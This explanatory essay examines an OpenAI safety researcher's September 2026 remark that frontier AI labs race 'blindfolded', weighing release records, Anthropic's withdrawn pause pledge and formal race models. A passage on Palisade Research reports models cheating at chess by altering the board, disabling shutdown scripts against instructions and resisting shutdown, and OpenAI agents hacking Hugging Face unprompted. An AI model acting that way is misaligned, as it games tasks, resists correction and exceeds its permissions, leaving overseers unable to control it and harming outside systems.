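# Juan Felipe Ceron Uribe's description of frontier AI labs as racing "blindfolded" (September 2026)

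## What did Ceron Uribe say, and in what setting?

Juan Felipe Ceron Uribe is a safety researcher at OpenAI. In September 2026 he appeared in a series of video interviews about the dangers of advanced AI, which the nonprofit Palisade Research recorded with current and former employees of the largest AI companies. Reuters quoted two sentences from his interview, in which he described the companies as racing one another "kind of blindfolded" and said it was anybody's guess whether the result would be a cure for cancer, the loss of every job or the death of everyone.

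A *frontier lab*, his phrase for these companies, builds the most capable general AI models. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind are the standard examples. *Alignment*, which appears in his job title, means getting an AI system to pursue what its developers intend. This is hard because developers do not write a modern model's behaviour as instructions. They train the model by reinforcing some outputs and discouraging others, then have to find out what it learned. A model that learned to please its graders can look just like one that learned to do the task, until somebody tests it in a situation where the two require different behaviour.

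### The two sentences

Reuters published the remark on 29 September 2026, in a story that The Jerusalem Post also ran as *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk*. "We should be taking very careful steps in AI development," Ceron Uribe said, but "instead what's happening is that frontier labs are racing each other, kind of blindfolded." He added that it was "anybody's guess" whether people would end up "either curing cancer or losing every job or maybe all dead". Press coverage of the series includes nothing else from his interview. No full transcript or reply from OpenAI has come to light, so public discussion of the remarks lacks any examples or qualifications he gave before or after them.

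Ceron Uribe's call for "very careful steps" is a vague judgement about what ought to happen. It includes no test, threshold or date, so one cannot tell whether a lab that delayed a model by three months for extra safety work would have satisfied him. The Italian technology site Punto Informatico found the same gap across the whole series, saying that the interviews describe the danger well but offer no shared solution. The wording is also fairly mild. Taking careful steps still means moving forward, so on its face he was calling for AI to be developed differently, not halted. He did not specify whether "we" meant OpenAI, the industry or everyone.

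He then made a factual claim, that the labs are racing each other. He named no company, but his employer, OpenAI, is a frontier lab, so the charge covers it too. His sentence presents the rivals as labs and doesn't mention China, which figures in much of the argument about AI policy. In this debate, a race means that developers move faster, or with less care, than they would choose if no rival could get ahead. Companies can compete hard without racing in this sense if they still take all the precautions they think necessary. His word "instead" contrasts the racing with the careful steps, which suggests that he meant a race in this stronger sense.

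In a spoken interview, Ceron Uribe's "kind of" could mean "partly", or it could mean that he knew the image was a little off. Under either reading, he was not claiming that the labs see nothing at all. It is also unclear what he thinks they cannot see. He may have meant the models themselves, since labs cannot fully inspect what a system has learned, or the future, since nobody has seen what much more capable systems would do to the world. His daily work on hidden failures in models favours the first reading, but his very next sentence is about consequences. The difference affects how his claim could be tested, because better instruments for looking inside models would answer a complaint about inspection but might do very little for a forecast about jobs or disease.

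"Anybody's guess" is a stronger claim than "I don't know", because it means that no one else knows either. Ceron Uribe didn't say the three outcomes were equally likely, and he gave no probabilities for them. Others in the series estimated the chance of extinction. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind said at least 10%, and Geoffrey Irving, who has worked at both OpenAI and DeepMind, said about even odds. A person could hold either estimate and still call the result anybody's guess. In his list, Ceron Uribe put "maybe" only before death. His "either ... or" is loose, since AI could both cure cancer and take every job. All three outcomes are extreme, and the list leaves out a future in which AI is useful, disruptive and survivable. It would be unfair to read much into that omission in one spoken sentence, but it matters if someone treats the list as a complete set of forecasts.

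### Where self-improving AI comes in

Reuters presented the interviews as a whole as warnings about companies rushing to build self-improving AI. It attributed that worry to a group of current and former researchers, "including those interviewed by Palisade", which implicitly includes Ceron Uribe. But none of his published words concern self-improvement, so the quotation alone doesn't show that he shares the worry.

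Ceron Uribe probably does share the worry. The better evidence is that he signed *Pacing the Frontier*, a public statement urging the US government to support international work on tools for slowing automated AI development if necessary. A copy of the list of signatories, saved under the same title by the GitHub user akrolsmir (2026) on 28 July 2026, lists him as "Safety Research, OpenAI".

*Recursive self-improvement*, the technical name for what Reuters had in mind, means that AI does the research that produces better AI, which then does that research better still, with little human involvement. The Jerusalem Post's copy of the story defines it more loosely, as a model's capacity to "continuously learn and gain new capabilities" almost without human help. That definition would also fit a model that merely keeps learning. For example, a customer-service model might update itself every night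 from the day's conversations. After a year of gaining skills without help, it might know the company's products better than any employee, but it would still learn by the method its designers gave it, and it would not have built a successor.

Suppose a model devises a better training method and uses it to train a second model. The second model is a better researcher, so it finds the next improvement sooner. If the first round takes twelve months and each later round takes half as long as the one before, all the rounds fit within two years, however many there are. But if the gain in research skill only just offsets the growing difficulty of finding improvements, progress continues at the old pace, and if the difficulty grows faster than that, progress slows. This question doesn't arise for the nightly learner, because what it learns isn't used to make a better learner.

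Some of the people who signed *Pacing the Frontier* explained the loop in comments that akrolsmir copied along with the names. Leo Gao of OpenAI compared it to a runaway nuclear chain reaction. Nicholas Joseph leads pretraining at Anthropic, the stage at which a model learns to predict large amounts of text. He wrote that every month the models do more of his team's work of building infrastructure, making code run faster, and designing and analysing experiments. He was not sure "if or where it tops out". What he describes falls short of the full definition, because people still direct the research. Down To Earth's *'We really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans'* explains the loop in plain language as "each model helps to build a better successor", but "helps" can mean anything from speeding up routine tasks to replacing the research staff.

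### The speaker

Ceron Uribe is a mentor in MATS, a fellowship programme that places newcomers to AI safety research with established researchers. MATS's mentor page, *OpenAI Safety Team*, lists him as an alignment research engineer in OpenAI's Safety Systems team with an interest in "mitigating catastrophic risks". He works on adversarial robustness, which is how well a model keeps to its intended behaviour when someone tries to make it fail, and on automated red-teaming, which uses software to attack a model so that its developers can find weak points before others do.

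So he has direct professional knowledge of one part of what he said. He spends his days breaking models, which makes him well placed to judge how many of their failures come as a surprise. He also works at one of the competing companies and presumably has a sense of how fast the race is moving, but nothing in his published role suggests that he sets release dates or sees what rivals are planning. He has no special expertise in cancer research or the labour market, and he claims none in saying "anybody's guess".

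OpenAI pays Ceron Uribe, which could bias what he says. Mary Phuong, a Google DeepMind researcher in the same series, told viewers that they should absolutely be wary of what she says because the lab pays her, according to Punto Informatico. It is hard to see how pay would bias Ceron Uribe toward this claim, because a lab might gain from the impression that its product is immensely powerful, but gains much less when an employee says it is running blindfolded. A likelier source of bias is that people who apply for jobs making AI safe already think it is dangerous.

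### Palisade Research and its interviews

Palisade Research tests AI models for behaviour that could threaten human control, and tells governments and the public what it finds. In one experiment it set OpenAI's model o1 to play chess against Stockfish, a very strong chess program, and o1 tried to win by altering the board position or disabling its opponent. In another, some models disabled the script meant to shut them down, even when the researchers had explicitly told them not to. In February 2026 Palisade Research reported a version of the shutdown test on a robot. An instruction to allow shutdown made resistance less common but did not end it in simulated trials. The group also briefs members of Congress and executive branch officials. It states on its website that its mission is to help people avoid "permanent disempowerment by strategic AI agents".

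In a December 2025 appeal for donations, the group said it was building a communications team under Petr Lebedev, a former writer and director at the science channel Veritasium. It opened a YouTube channel two months later. Its director, Jeffrey Ladish, had left a security job at Anthropic in 2022. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported in April that he had come to think there was now plenty of research on how AI might evade human control, but that the field lacked people who could explain it to the public. The group, which has a settled view of the danger, published the interviews on a separate site, frominside.ai.

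Palisade recorded 22 interviews and had published 12 of them, according to SMARTmania, a Czech technology site that drew on the project's list of questions and answers. The site reports that Palisade approached people through its own contacts, that most of those who agreed had something they wanted to say, and that safety teams were overrepresented. It also reports that the only person in the series with a background at Anthropic is Ladish, who heads Palisade.

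This kind of selection can make a minority view look much more common than it is. Suppose a tenth of a lab's staff regard human extinction as a serious possibility, and Palisade is nine times as likely to reach one of them and persuade them to be interviewed as it is for one of their colleagues. Half of its interviews would then feature that view. The real proportions could be higher or lower, and they can't be determined from the interviews. For the same reason, an average of the speakers' estimates of extinction would not reliably show what insiders think.

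Agreement among the speakers is weaker evidence than it looks, because one organisation reached them through its own network and they have quite possibly been talking to each other for years. Twelve interviews can still establish that a view exists in a certain place. Ceron Uribe's interview, for example, shows that someone who works on safety at OpenAI was willing to call the industry's conduct blindfolded, on camera and under his own name. The interviews also record people's reasons, which a questionnaire usually doesn't capture.

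The series may also be biased in the other direction. In *The AI Preference Cascade Reaches Farther*, the blogger thezvi observed that projects like this one tend to feature former employees because the labs discourage current ones from speaking, mostly through workplace culture and sometimes by withholding permission, especially at Anthropic. If so, the series is also missing worried employees who kept quiet, and current employees like Ceron Uribe are among its less common participants. In the same post, thezvi argues against the theory that such warnings are marketing, since companies that wanted to spread fear of their products would be unlikely to silence the employees best placed to do it. The argument is reasonable, though some current Anthropic employees were openly sharing their fears on social media that same month.

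Other evidence of insider opinion also has flaws. *Pacing the Frontier* had 1,134 signatures by 28 July, 330 of them from OpenAI, which suggests that Ceron Uribe's concern about pace is not unusual within the company. But the signers chose themselves, and they did not all agree. In the comments that akrolsmir saved, Jeremy Hadfield of Anthropic wrote that he did not believe the pace was dangerous yet, and Nate Kratzer of Meta thought good outcomes the most likely. In November the news site Axios drew on more than two dozen anonymous interviews about disputes inside OpenAI and Anthropic. According to Wright's (2026) summary in *OpenAI and Anthropic Employees Are Reportedly Clashing With Company Leaders*, some researchers wanted all new training halted, while others held that people would always be able to outsmart and control the models. Anonymity lets people speak with less risk, but it also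 stops readers from checking who they are. The broadest sample that SMARTmania mentions is a survey by the research group AI Impacts with 1,489 respondents, but only about one in ten of the people approached replied.

### September 2026

The series came out three weeks after Jacob Coxon's resignation brought the subject into the general news. Coxon had spent three years doing pretraining research at OpenAI and Anthropic, and had signed *Pacing the Frontier* in July while still at Anthropic. He resigned on Tuesday 8 September, according to Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026), and gave his reasons on X. The New Republic's *Anthropic Insiders Casually Admit AI Could "Kill All Humans"* reproduced posts in which he wrote that neither company was acting responsibly: "They are racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives." Superintelligence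 here means AI far more capable than any human. Coxon thus linked the race to self-improvement, a link missing from Ceron Uribe's published words.

Two days later, in NPR's *Former Anthropic researcher outlines threat of AI going rogue* (2026), an interviewer asked him what he had seen. He said it was mostly how fast the systems' capabilities were accelerating, while nobody yet knew how to control them safely or whether anyone would solve that problem in time. He also pointed to July, when OpenAI's agents hacked outside infrastructure without being told to, targeting the AI company Hugging Face.

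Colleagues who had stayed at Anthropic supported him publicly. Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher there, wrote that the company was trying its best but did not yet have a plan for aligning a superintelligence. Samuel Marks, another safety researcher there, wrote that more senior employees were generally more worried. This is his impression, and nobody has published a count. If he is right, the over-representation of safety staff in Palisade's series matters less than it first appears, because other staff would be worried too.

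Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) reports that many commentators took Hubinger's post, which came weeks before a share offering that could value Anthropic at $2 trillion, for either a blunder or calculated "fear marketing". The article counters that leading figures in AI had been saying the same for years. Later in the month, Reuters reported that Anthropic planned to warn prospective investors of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Companies disclose risks to investors partly to protect themselves from lawsuits, so the warning is weak evidence of what anyone at Anthropic believes, but it would be an unusual way to advertise. In Hall's *AI insiders fear extinction. Security experts see a familiar fight*, security specialists objected that the incidents already on record called for tighter oversight, not panic.

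Ceron Uribe's complaint was already familiar when his video appeared. *Why are the people building the most powerful AI so worried* (Huo, 2026) had reported researchers' concerns that the leading companies were too intent on racing while safety fell behind. On 12 September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a slower pace, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, agreed. *AISN #81* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026), an issue of the Center for AI Safety's newsletter, noted a surge in public attention to AI risk. On 17 September PBS News (2026), in *As AI behavior raises concerns*, reported that OpenAI had disclosed six new cases of "concerning or unexpected" behaviour by its models. Anthropic and OpenAI nevertheless released new models that month, but on 28 September, the day before the Reuters story, OpenAI said it was holding back a more powerful one.

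## Are the frontier labs racing each other?

Ceron Uribe's charge is serious only if fear of a rival makes a lab take less time or care than it otherwise would. Four things would be evidence of that: models released in response to a competitor's launch, safety tests cut short to meet a deadline, safety promises withdrawn because competitors had not made them, and leaders who say they would slow down if the others did. Launch dates are the easiest to check but the weakest evidence, since phone makers also launch finished products a week early to upstage a rival. A withdrawn promise is much better evidence, especially when the company gives its competitors as the reason.

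### The release record

The table below lists the main general-purpose models that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have released since July 2026. It leaves out models built only for images, speech, security work or biology. The last column counts the days since the same lab's previous release. Except for November, the dates come from OpenAI's *Changelog* (2026), Anthropic's *Release notes* (2026) and Google's list of updates for developers (2026). The November dates come from Google Cloud's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform release notes* (2026), TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026) and endoflife.date (2026), a site that tracks software versions.

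| Date (2026) | Lab | Models | Days since its last |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 July | OpenAI | GPT-5.6 Sol, Terra and Luna | 77 |
| 21 July | Google | Gemini 3.6 Flash and 3.5 Flash-Lite | 63 |
| 24 July | Anthropic | Claude Opus 5 | 24 |
| 13 August | Google | Gemini 3.7 Flash | 23 |
| 1 September | Anthropic | Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 | 39 |
| 2 September | Google | Gemini 3.8 Flash | 20 |
| 3 September | OpenAI | GPT-6 Astra | 56 |
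| 22 September | Anthropic | Claude Opus 5.5 | 21 |
| 22 September | OpenAI | GPT-6 Sol and Luna | 19 |
| 28 September | Anthropic | Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 6 |
| 29 September | OpenAI | GPT-6.1 Sol | 7 |
| 7 October | Anthropic | Claude Haiku 5.5 | 9 |
| 13 October | Google | Gemini 4 Argon | 41 |
| 26 October | OpenAI | GPT-6.1 Terra | 27 |
| 9 November | Anthropic | Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 | 33 |
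| 10 November | Google | Gemini 4 Carbon | 28 |
| 12 November | Google | Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 2 |
| 17 November | OpenAI | GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol | 22 |
| 18 November | Google | Gemini 4 Neon | 6 |

The table lists nineteen releases in nineteen weeks. In it, OpenAI released something every 26 days on average, Anthropic every 22 and Google every 20. In early December, each lab's November model was still its strongest.

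These averages exaggerate the pace at the frontier because they include small, cheap models such as GPT-6 Luna and Claude Haiku 5.5. Amar Ujala's Hindi news story *एआई की रेस हुई तेज* ("The AI race speeds up", 2026) counted 44 models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta in 2026 up to 18 November, and that count exaggerates the pace for the same reason.

Looking at the top models alone is more useful. Going by the dates on endoflife.date, OpenAI's main models since GPT-5, in August 2025, came out 97, 29, 84, 49, 77, 56 and 75 days apart. These gaps are short, but they aren't getting steadily shorter. Anthropic sped up a little, taking 84 days to go from Fable 5 to Fable 5.1 and 69 days to go from Fable 5.1 to Fable 5.2.

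OpenAI's GPT-5.2 is the best example of a release made in response to a rival. OpenAI released GPT-5.1 on 12 November 2025, Google launched Gemini 3 Pro on 18 November, and OpenAI followed with GPT-5.2 on 11 December, 29 days after GPT-5.1. 9to5Mac calls GPT-5.2 the "code red" model and describes it as a response to Gemini.

Launches on the same day are weaker evidence of a race than they look. OpenAI and Anthropic both released models on 22 September, as they had on 5 February, when GPT-5.3-Codex and Claude Opus 4.6 came out. But each lab released models on six of the 95 weekdays in the table's nineteen weeks. If both had picked their days at random, they would have had about a one in three chance of sharing at least one. The launches on three consecutive days in early September look more deliberate, as do the five between 9 and 18 November. However, OpenAI had already delayed GPT-6 Astra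 for safety reasons, so the timing of its September launch may be partly a coincidence.

Google announced in July that it would move to almost monthly releases. Aragon Research's *Google Teases Gemini 4 after Record Q2* interprets the schedule as an attempt to counter OpenAI and Anthropic. Google kept to it, releasing at least one new model every month through November. An analyst at Constellation Research wrote in *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra* (2026) that OpenAI's pace of releases had fallen behind that of its rivals.

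The contest for first place is close. In late October, about two weeks after releasing Argon, Google announced Gemini 4 Carbon, which led the testing firm Artificial Analysis's index of model capabilities. Most customers could not yet use Carbon, as thezvi complained. It became generally available on 10 November, one day after Claude Fable 5.2, which then took the top spot, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic's Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model*. Announcing a model weeks early is a good way to claim a lead, but Google was also giving security specialists a preview of Carbon during those weeks, a sensible precaution with a model that can find software flaws.

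Prices moved just as closely. Anthropic cut the price of its top model by 20% on 9 November, to $8 per million tokens (fragments of words) of input and $40 per million of output. Eight days later OpenAI also cut its prices by 20%, to exactly the same levels. This is fierce competition for customers, but matching a price doesn't require a lab to skip safety tests.

### Have the labs cut safety testing short?

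Training a new model takes too long to be a quick response to a rival's launch, but a lab can choose how long to hold a model that is nearly ready. Much of the safety testing happens in that period. In April 2025 the Financial Times, citing eight people familiar with the testing, reported that OpenAI had cut the time it gave staff and outside testers from months to days, under pressure to keep its competitive edge. If they were right, this is direct evidence of racing in the stronger sense, though it concerns one lab more than a year before Ceron Uribe's interview.

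OpenAI's handling of GPT-6 Astra in 2026, however, suggests that the company does not care only about beating Anthropic and Google to market. According to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026), OpenAI slowed the release to add safety testing after determining that the model could reach the "critical" level for cybersecurity in its own risk framework. A model at that level can potentially find and exploit unknown flaws in well-protected systems without step-by-step human guidance. OpenAI first gave Astra to a limited set of organisations, and restricted its strongest hacking abilities to a small group of trusted testers.

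The intervals in the table don't show how long the labs tested each model. GPT-6.1 Sol came out seven days after GPT-6 Sol, but OpenAI may have tested it for longer, since tests of two models can overlap. A modest update to a tested model may also need fewer new tests. A fast schedule does make outside review harder. Thezvi had been reviewing Google's safety documents for Argon when the announcement of Carbon made most of that work obsolete. If a lab replaces a model after a month, independent researchers may not finish studying its risks until customers have moved on.

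### Anthropic's promise to pause

The clearest evidence of racing comes from Anthropic's safety policy. The company's first Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, defined capability levels and the protections each would require. Anthropic also committed to pausing development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place before a model reached the next level, as GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains.

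Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped the company's commitment to stop development when it lacked adequate safeguards, whatever its competitors were doing. Under the 2023 policy, if tests had suggested that the next model could help someone make a biological weapon, Anthropic would have had to stop until it could reliably block such requests. It now promises to match or surpass its competitors' safety efforts, and to delay development only under narrower conditions, according to Slashdot's *Anthropic Drops Flagship Safety Pledge*, which summarises a TIME article.

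Anthropic argued in the new policy that if one developer paused while others went ahead with weak safeguards, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes this passage. It also reports that Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, told TIME that it no longer made sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead". The company also blamed the political climate. Firstpost quotes its complaint that policy had shifted towards "prioritising AI competitiveness and economic growth", while discussion of safety had made little progress at the federal level.

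This fits the definition of a race almost exactly, because Anthropic was saying that it would accept stricter limits if its rivals did. The new promise also has a weakness the old one lacked. If every lab promises only to match the others, they can all keep their word while standards stay low.

Still, dropping the promise to pause doesn't mean Anthropic has skipped a precaution. Nobody outside the company can tell whether it has since gone ahead with a model that the old rule would have stopped. Version 3.0 also contains a safety roadmap, risk reports and provisions for external review, which could lead to more care in practice than a pause the company might never have triggered.

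On 18 November, the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, organised a statement that called Anthropic "not a safe AI company" and accused it of warning against self-improving AI while racing to build it first. The organisers also cited the February decision, The Next Web reported in *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (2026). The signatories ranged from safety researchers to accelerationists, who want AI to advance as fast as possible, and included the computer scientist Judea Pearl, the psychologist Steven Pinker and the physicist Max Tegmark. The organisers counted more than 1,000 signatures by 24 November.

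There is no known direct reply from Anthropic. In September it had said that it would welcome a "lawful, verifiable way" for the industry to pace the release of powerful models together, according to *Inside the snowballing conversations at AI companies about a doomsday*, a New York Times article reprinted in The Straits Times.

The statement shows how widespread the accusation of racing has become, but it adds little evidence because it relies on information Anthropic had already made public. Singling out Anthropic is also a bit misleading, because the company drew attention in February partly for withdrawing an unusually strong promise. Labs that never made such a promise could not draw attention in that way.

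### What the labs' leaders say

Others besides Kaplan cite competitors. *OpenAI is begging for someone to slow the AI race* (Curi, Mills and Fried, 2026) found that executives and researchers increasingly believe they are in a race they cannot safely slow on their own. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wrote in early September that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly "at maximum speed for much longer". His wording suggests he thought some more time at that speed was acceptable. Sam Altman told employees at a meeting that OpenAI was willing to slow down alongside rival labs, according to two attendees who spoke to The New York Times.

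The Trump administration has argued against a pause. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on 8 September that the United States could not pause because "the Chinese won't pause", and that nothing else would matter if China pulled ahead on AI.

Executives who say this deserve a little suspicion, because blaming competitors for a company's speed also excuses it. Curi and her co-authors quote Alex Bores, a New York state legislator, who pointed to the tech industry's long history of saying one thing in public while paying lobbyists to do the opposite. Geoffrey Irving, one of the researchers in Palisade's series, told Reuters that the companies exaggerate how far this is purely a coordination problem. He said, "Their version of pacing the frontier is 'don't speed up a lot'". According to The Jerusalem Post, employees in the series also described pressure from inside the labs, which they said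 celebrate people who build new models more than people who urge caution. That would push a lab to hurry even if it had no rivals.

The heads of Google DeepMind and xAI joined Altman in endorsing Amodei's September call for a slower pace, but International Business Times Australia's *OpenAI vs Anthropic vs Gemini vs Grok* found nothing resembling a pause in the first week of October. On 7 October alone, Anthropic released Claude Haiku 5.5 and OpenAI began rolling out a new GPT-6 interface for ChatGPT.

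### Money and China

Anthropic's finances would make slowing down painful. Its revenue was $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up from $1.4 billion a year earlier, according to a securities filing described by Fortune in *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (2026). Quarter-over-quarter growth fell to about 47%, from about 144% in the second quarter, and the company made an operating loss of $567 million. It also disclosed about $895 billion in future spending commitments, mostly for computing and infrastructure, which is about thirteen years of revenue at the third quarter's rate. Unless the bills are spread over a very long period, Anthropic has to keep growing fast to pay them, and it will struggle to do so if customers think a competitor has a better model.

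Planned share sales add to the pressure, because investors valuing a company will notice if its model drops from first place to third. Thezvi reported in late October that Anthropic had filed its S-1, the document a US company must publish before offering shares to the public, and had arranged $63 billion of debt to pay for TPUs. OpenAI is also planning a share sale, although Altman has suggested that he might delay it to focus on safety.

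The financial ties between the labs complicate this, though. Google, which competes with Anthropic, designs the AI chips called TPUs. Google Cloud also began selling access to Claude Fable 5.2 the day Anthropic launched it, and Google made its own Carbon generally available the next day. Google therefore has something to gain when Anthropic does well, which ought to weaken any wish to beat it whatever the consequences.

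Chinese developers limit how long the American labs can wait without losing their lead. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026), the machine-learning researcher Sebastian Raschka compared the benchmark scores of closed models and open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. He calculated that on 3 December the best open-weight model, the Chinese Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best publicly available closed models. Anthropic's two latest top models came out 69 days apart, and OpenAI's came out 75 days apart, so a lab that skipped one release would lose most of its lead.

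Raschka's comparison probably makes the labs' position look worse than it is, because it covers only public models. OpenAI, for example, has had a stronger unreleased model. But customers choose among the models on sale, so the gap between those models is the one that matters for revenue.

### Models the labs have held back

After its agents hacked Hugging Face in July, OpenAI paused parts of its frontier-model development. Engadget's *OpenAI says GPT-6 Astra is 'the most intelligent and aligned model'* speculated in early September that Astra might be the company's last major release for a while. OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol and Luna 19 days after Astra, followed by GPT-6.2 Astra in November. The pause may have slowed work inside the company, but the release dates show no clear slowdown.

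OpenAI said on 28 September that it was holding back a stronger model. This is better evidence of restraint, though the company released GPT-6.1 Sol the next day. A lab can still use a model that it doesn't sell. On 8 September, OpenAI had announced that an unreleased model more powerful than Astra, which may or may not have been the same one, had solved one of the seven Millennium Prize problems in mathematics. Researchers can also use such a model to help build its successor. Holding back a release therefore slows the competition for customers without necessarily slowing the competition to build the most capable AI, which worries many of the people Palisade interviewed.

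All three labs also restrict versions of their models that could help attackers. Claude Mythos 5.2 is the same underlying model as Fable 5.2 but with fewer cybersecurity and biology safeguards, and Anthropic offers it only to organisations it has vetted. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* page, many questions to Fable 5.2 about those subjects go to a less capable model instead. Only security customers that OpenAI has approved can use GPT-6 Cyber, which during tests turned up 81 serious flaws in the Firefox browser that nobody had known about. Google also limits the cyber versions of Carbon and Neon to approved users.

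These restrictions cost money, because a lab that is stricter than its rivals can lose customers to them. OpenAI acknowledged that its safeguards on GPT-6.2 would block some legitimate security research, and TecAdmin suggested that security teams might be better off with Anthropic's Mythos 5.2 or OpenAI's separate programme for defenders. Anthropic advertised that Fable 5.2 triggered about 55% fewer blocks on legitimate requests than the model before it. Better filters could explain the drop without any loss of safety. But the labs have a commercial reason to loosen safeguards, and outsiders would have trouble telling an improved filter from a laxer one.

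Restraint extends beyond the American companies. Moonshot, which makes Kimi, announced that it had kept K3.1 Pro's hacking abilities below what it could have produced, so that a freely downloadable model would not advance the state of the art in cyberattacks. Thezvi quotes the company as saying it plans to raise that limit over time.

The labs' staff have also worked together on safety. In late September, OpenAI's chief scientist and an Anthropic co-founder co-wrote a paper urging policymakers to examine how the industry is building self-improving AI. Pamela Mishkin, formerly of OpenAI, announced a Coalition of Concerned AI Staff that month to help employees hold their companies to their safety commitments. Formal agreements between the companies are harder. Two people told The New York Times that the labs feared antitrust trouble if they agreed to take a break, and critics called September's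 show of unity a cartel.

### What internal documents could add

On the public evidence, the labs are competing very hard, and at least one has weakened a safety promise because of its rivals. Ceron Uribe's word "racing" is fair to that extent. It is still unclear whether competition has led any lab to release a particular model with less testing, apart from the Financial Times' anonymous accounts of OpenAI in 2025.

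Better evidence of whether the labs are racing would include each lab's launch calendar, with any changes made in the days after a rival's announcement. It would also include when each model finished training, when its safety tests began, and whether anyone on the safety team was refused more time. If a lab brought a launch forward by two weeks over a tester's written objection, that would be stronger evidence than the whole table of release dates. Anthropic's new risk reports might reveal some of this, but its policy allows redactions, and a company about to sell shares has good reason to keep such an objection private.

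## Could one lab slow down while the others went on?

Geoffrey Irving thinks a frontier lab could stop on its own, and that the companies overstate their coordination problem. Their executives mostly say they would need other labs to stop too. At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, an interviewer asked Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, whether he would advocate a pause if he knew every competitor would also pause. "I think so," he said. Dario Amodei of Anthropic said he would prefer that too, but that an enforceable agreement was very hard to get. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Racing to Ruin*, start from this exchange and ask why coordination should be so hard.

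Whether one lab could slow down depends on how the others would respond. No lab has tried it for long, so much of the serious work on the question uses mathematical models, two of which bear directly on Irving's claim.

### A race in which care costs speed

In *Racing to the Precipice* (2013), Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman imagined several teams competing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability and chooses a level of safety, *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (total safety). The team with the highest score, capability minus safety, wins. Its AI works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster. A team gets 1 if its own AI works, 1 − *e* if a rival's AI works, and 0 if there is a disaster, where *e* stands for enmity. At *e* = 0 a team values a rival's success as much as its own, and at *e* = 1 a rival's success is as bad for it as a disaster.

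Suppose all the teams know each other's capabilities, and the leader is ahead of the second team by *D*. The second team can win only by setting its safety more than *D* below the leader's level, *s*. Its chance of getting a working AI is then just under *s* − *D*. If it lets the leader win, its expected value is *s*(1 − *e*). The second team therefore does better by cutting safety whenever *s* × *e* is greater than *D*, so the leader can set its safety no higher than *D*/*e* without giving the second team a reason to undercut it.

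With a lead of 0.2 and an enmity of 0.5, the leader can raise its safety to 0.4 and still win, which leaves a 60% risk of disaster. If it chose 0.6 instead, the rival could win with safety of just under 0.4. Winning would be worth almost 0.4 to the rival and letting the leader win only 0.3, so the rival would race and the leader would have to lower its safety. At an enmity of 1, the same lead allows safety of only 0.2, and the risk is 80%. At an enmity of 0.2 or less, the leader could take every precaution and still win.

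Armstrong and his co-authors don't discuss a leader that drops out, but their rules show what would happen. With only two teams, the one left behind has no competitor and can choose total safety, so the risk falls from 60% to zero. But if a third team is 0.05 behind the second, the second team leads by only 0.05 once the leader has gone. At an enmity of 0.5, its safety level is then just 0.1, and the risk rises from 60% to 90%. So whether a lone exit helps depends on how close together the remaining teams are. In the autumn of 2026 the top labs were overtaking each other within weeks, which in this model makes a leader's exit less likely to reduce the risk.

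The model is deliberately crude. It has one race with one winner, and every precaution slows a lab down. Real precautions sometimes make up for the delay, as when customers prefer a model that doesn't delete their files. The figures for *D* and *e* above are only examples, since nobody knows how to measure either for real labs.

### Two kinds of blindness

The paper's oddest result is that knowing more about capabilities tends to make the race more dangerous. The table below gives the total risk of disaster for two teams, calculated from the paper's formulas. Capability varies twice as much as safety can in the middle column, where enmity is 1, and half as much in the right-hand column, where enmity is 0.5.

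| What each team knows | Capability matters more | Capability matters less |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability, not even its own | 0% | 50% |
| Only its own capability | 33% | 78% |
| Everyone's capability | 42% | 67% |

In the model, teams are always safest when they know no one's capability, including their own, because they then have no particular reason to gamble. A team that learns it is weak may cut safety to make up the difference, and a leader that learns a rival is right behind it cuts safety to stay ahead. The safety ranking of the other two conditions can reverse, as it does in the right-hand column, where enmity is low and cutting corners gains a team a lot.

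This makes racing blindfolded safer than racing with open eyes only if being blindfolded means not knowing the teams' capabilities. Ceron Uribe may well have meant that labs cannot tell what their own systems will do. The teams in the model don't have that problem, because each knows exactly how safe its AI is. A lab that believes its safety is 0.9 when it is really 0.4 will run a 60% risk while thinking it is running a 10% one, and ignorance of its rivals won't protect it from that mistake.

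In practice it is hard to cure the second kind of blindness without also curing the first, because a lab that publishes what it learned from testing a model also shows its rivals how capable the model is. But Armstrong and his co-authors note that secrecy can get in the way of the trust an agreement would need.

### Watching a rival stop

In the 2013 model the teams choose once, so none can respond when a rival stops. Fudenberg and Koh built a model in which two firms can. Both advance their technology at the same speed, and each chooses when to stop for good. A firm's profits rise with its own technology and fall with its rival's. While either firm is still advancing, there is some risk of a disaster that permanently ends both firms' profits, and that risk never falls as the technology improves. The risk comes from developing the technology, not from using it, so once both firms have stopped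 they are safe and keep earning money from what they have built.

If its rival has already stopped, a firm carries on only while more progress raises its profits faster, in proportion, than it adds to the risk of disaster. Past a certain point, it would rather stop too. When each firm can see immediately what the other is doing, neither goes beyond that point, because a firm that stops there knows its rival will notice and want to stop as well. Under these conditions Irving is right, because if one firm stopped, the other would soon follow.

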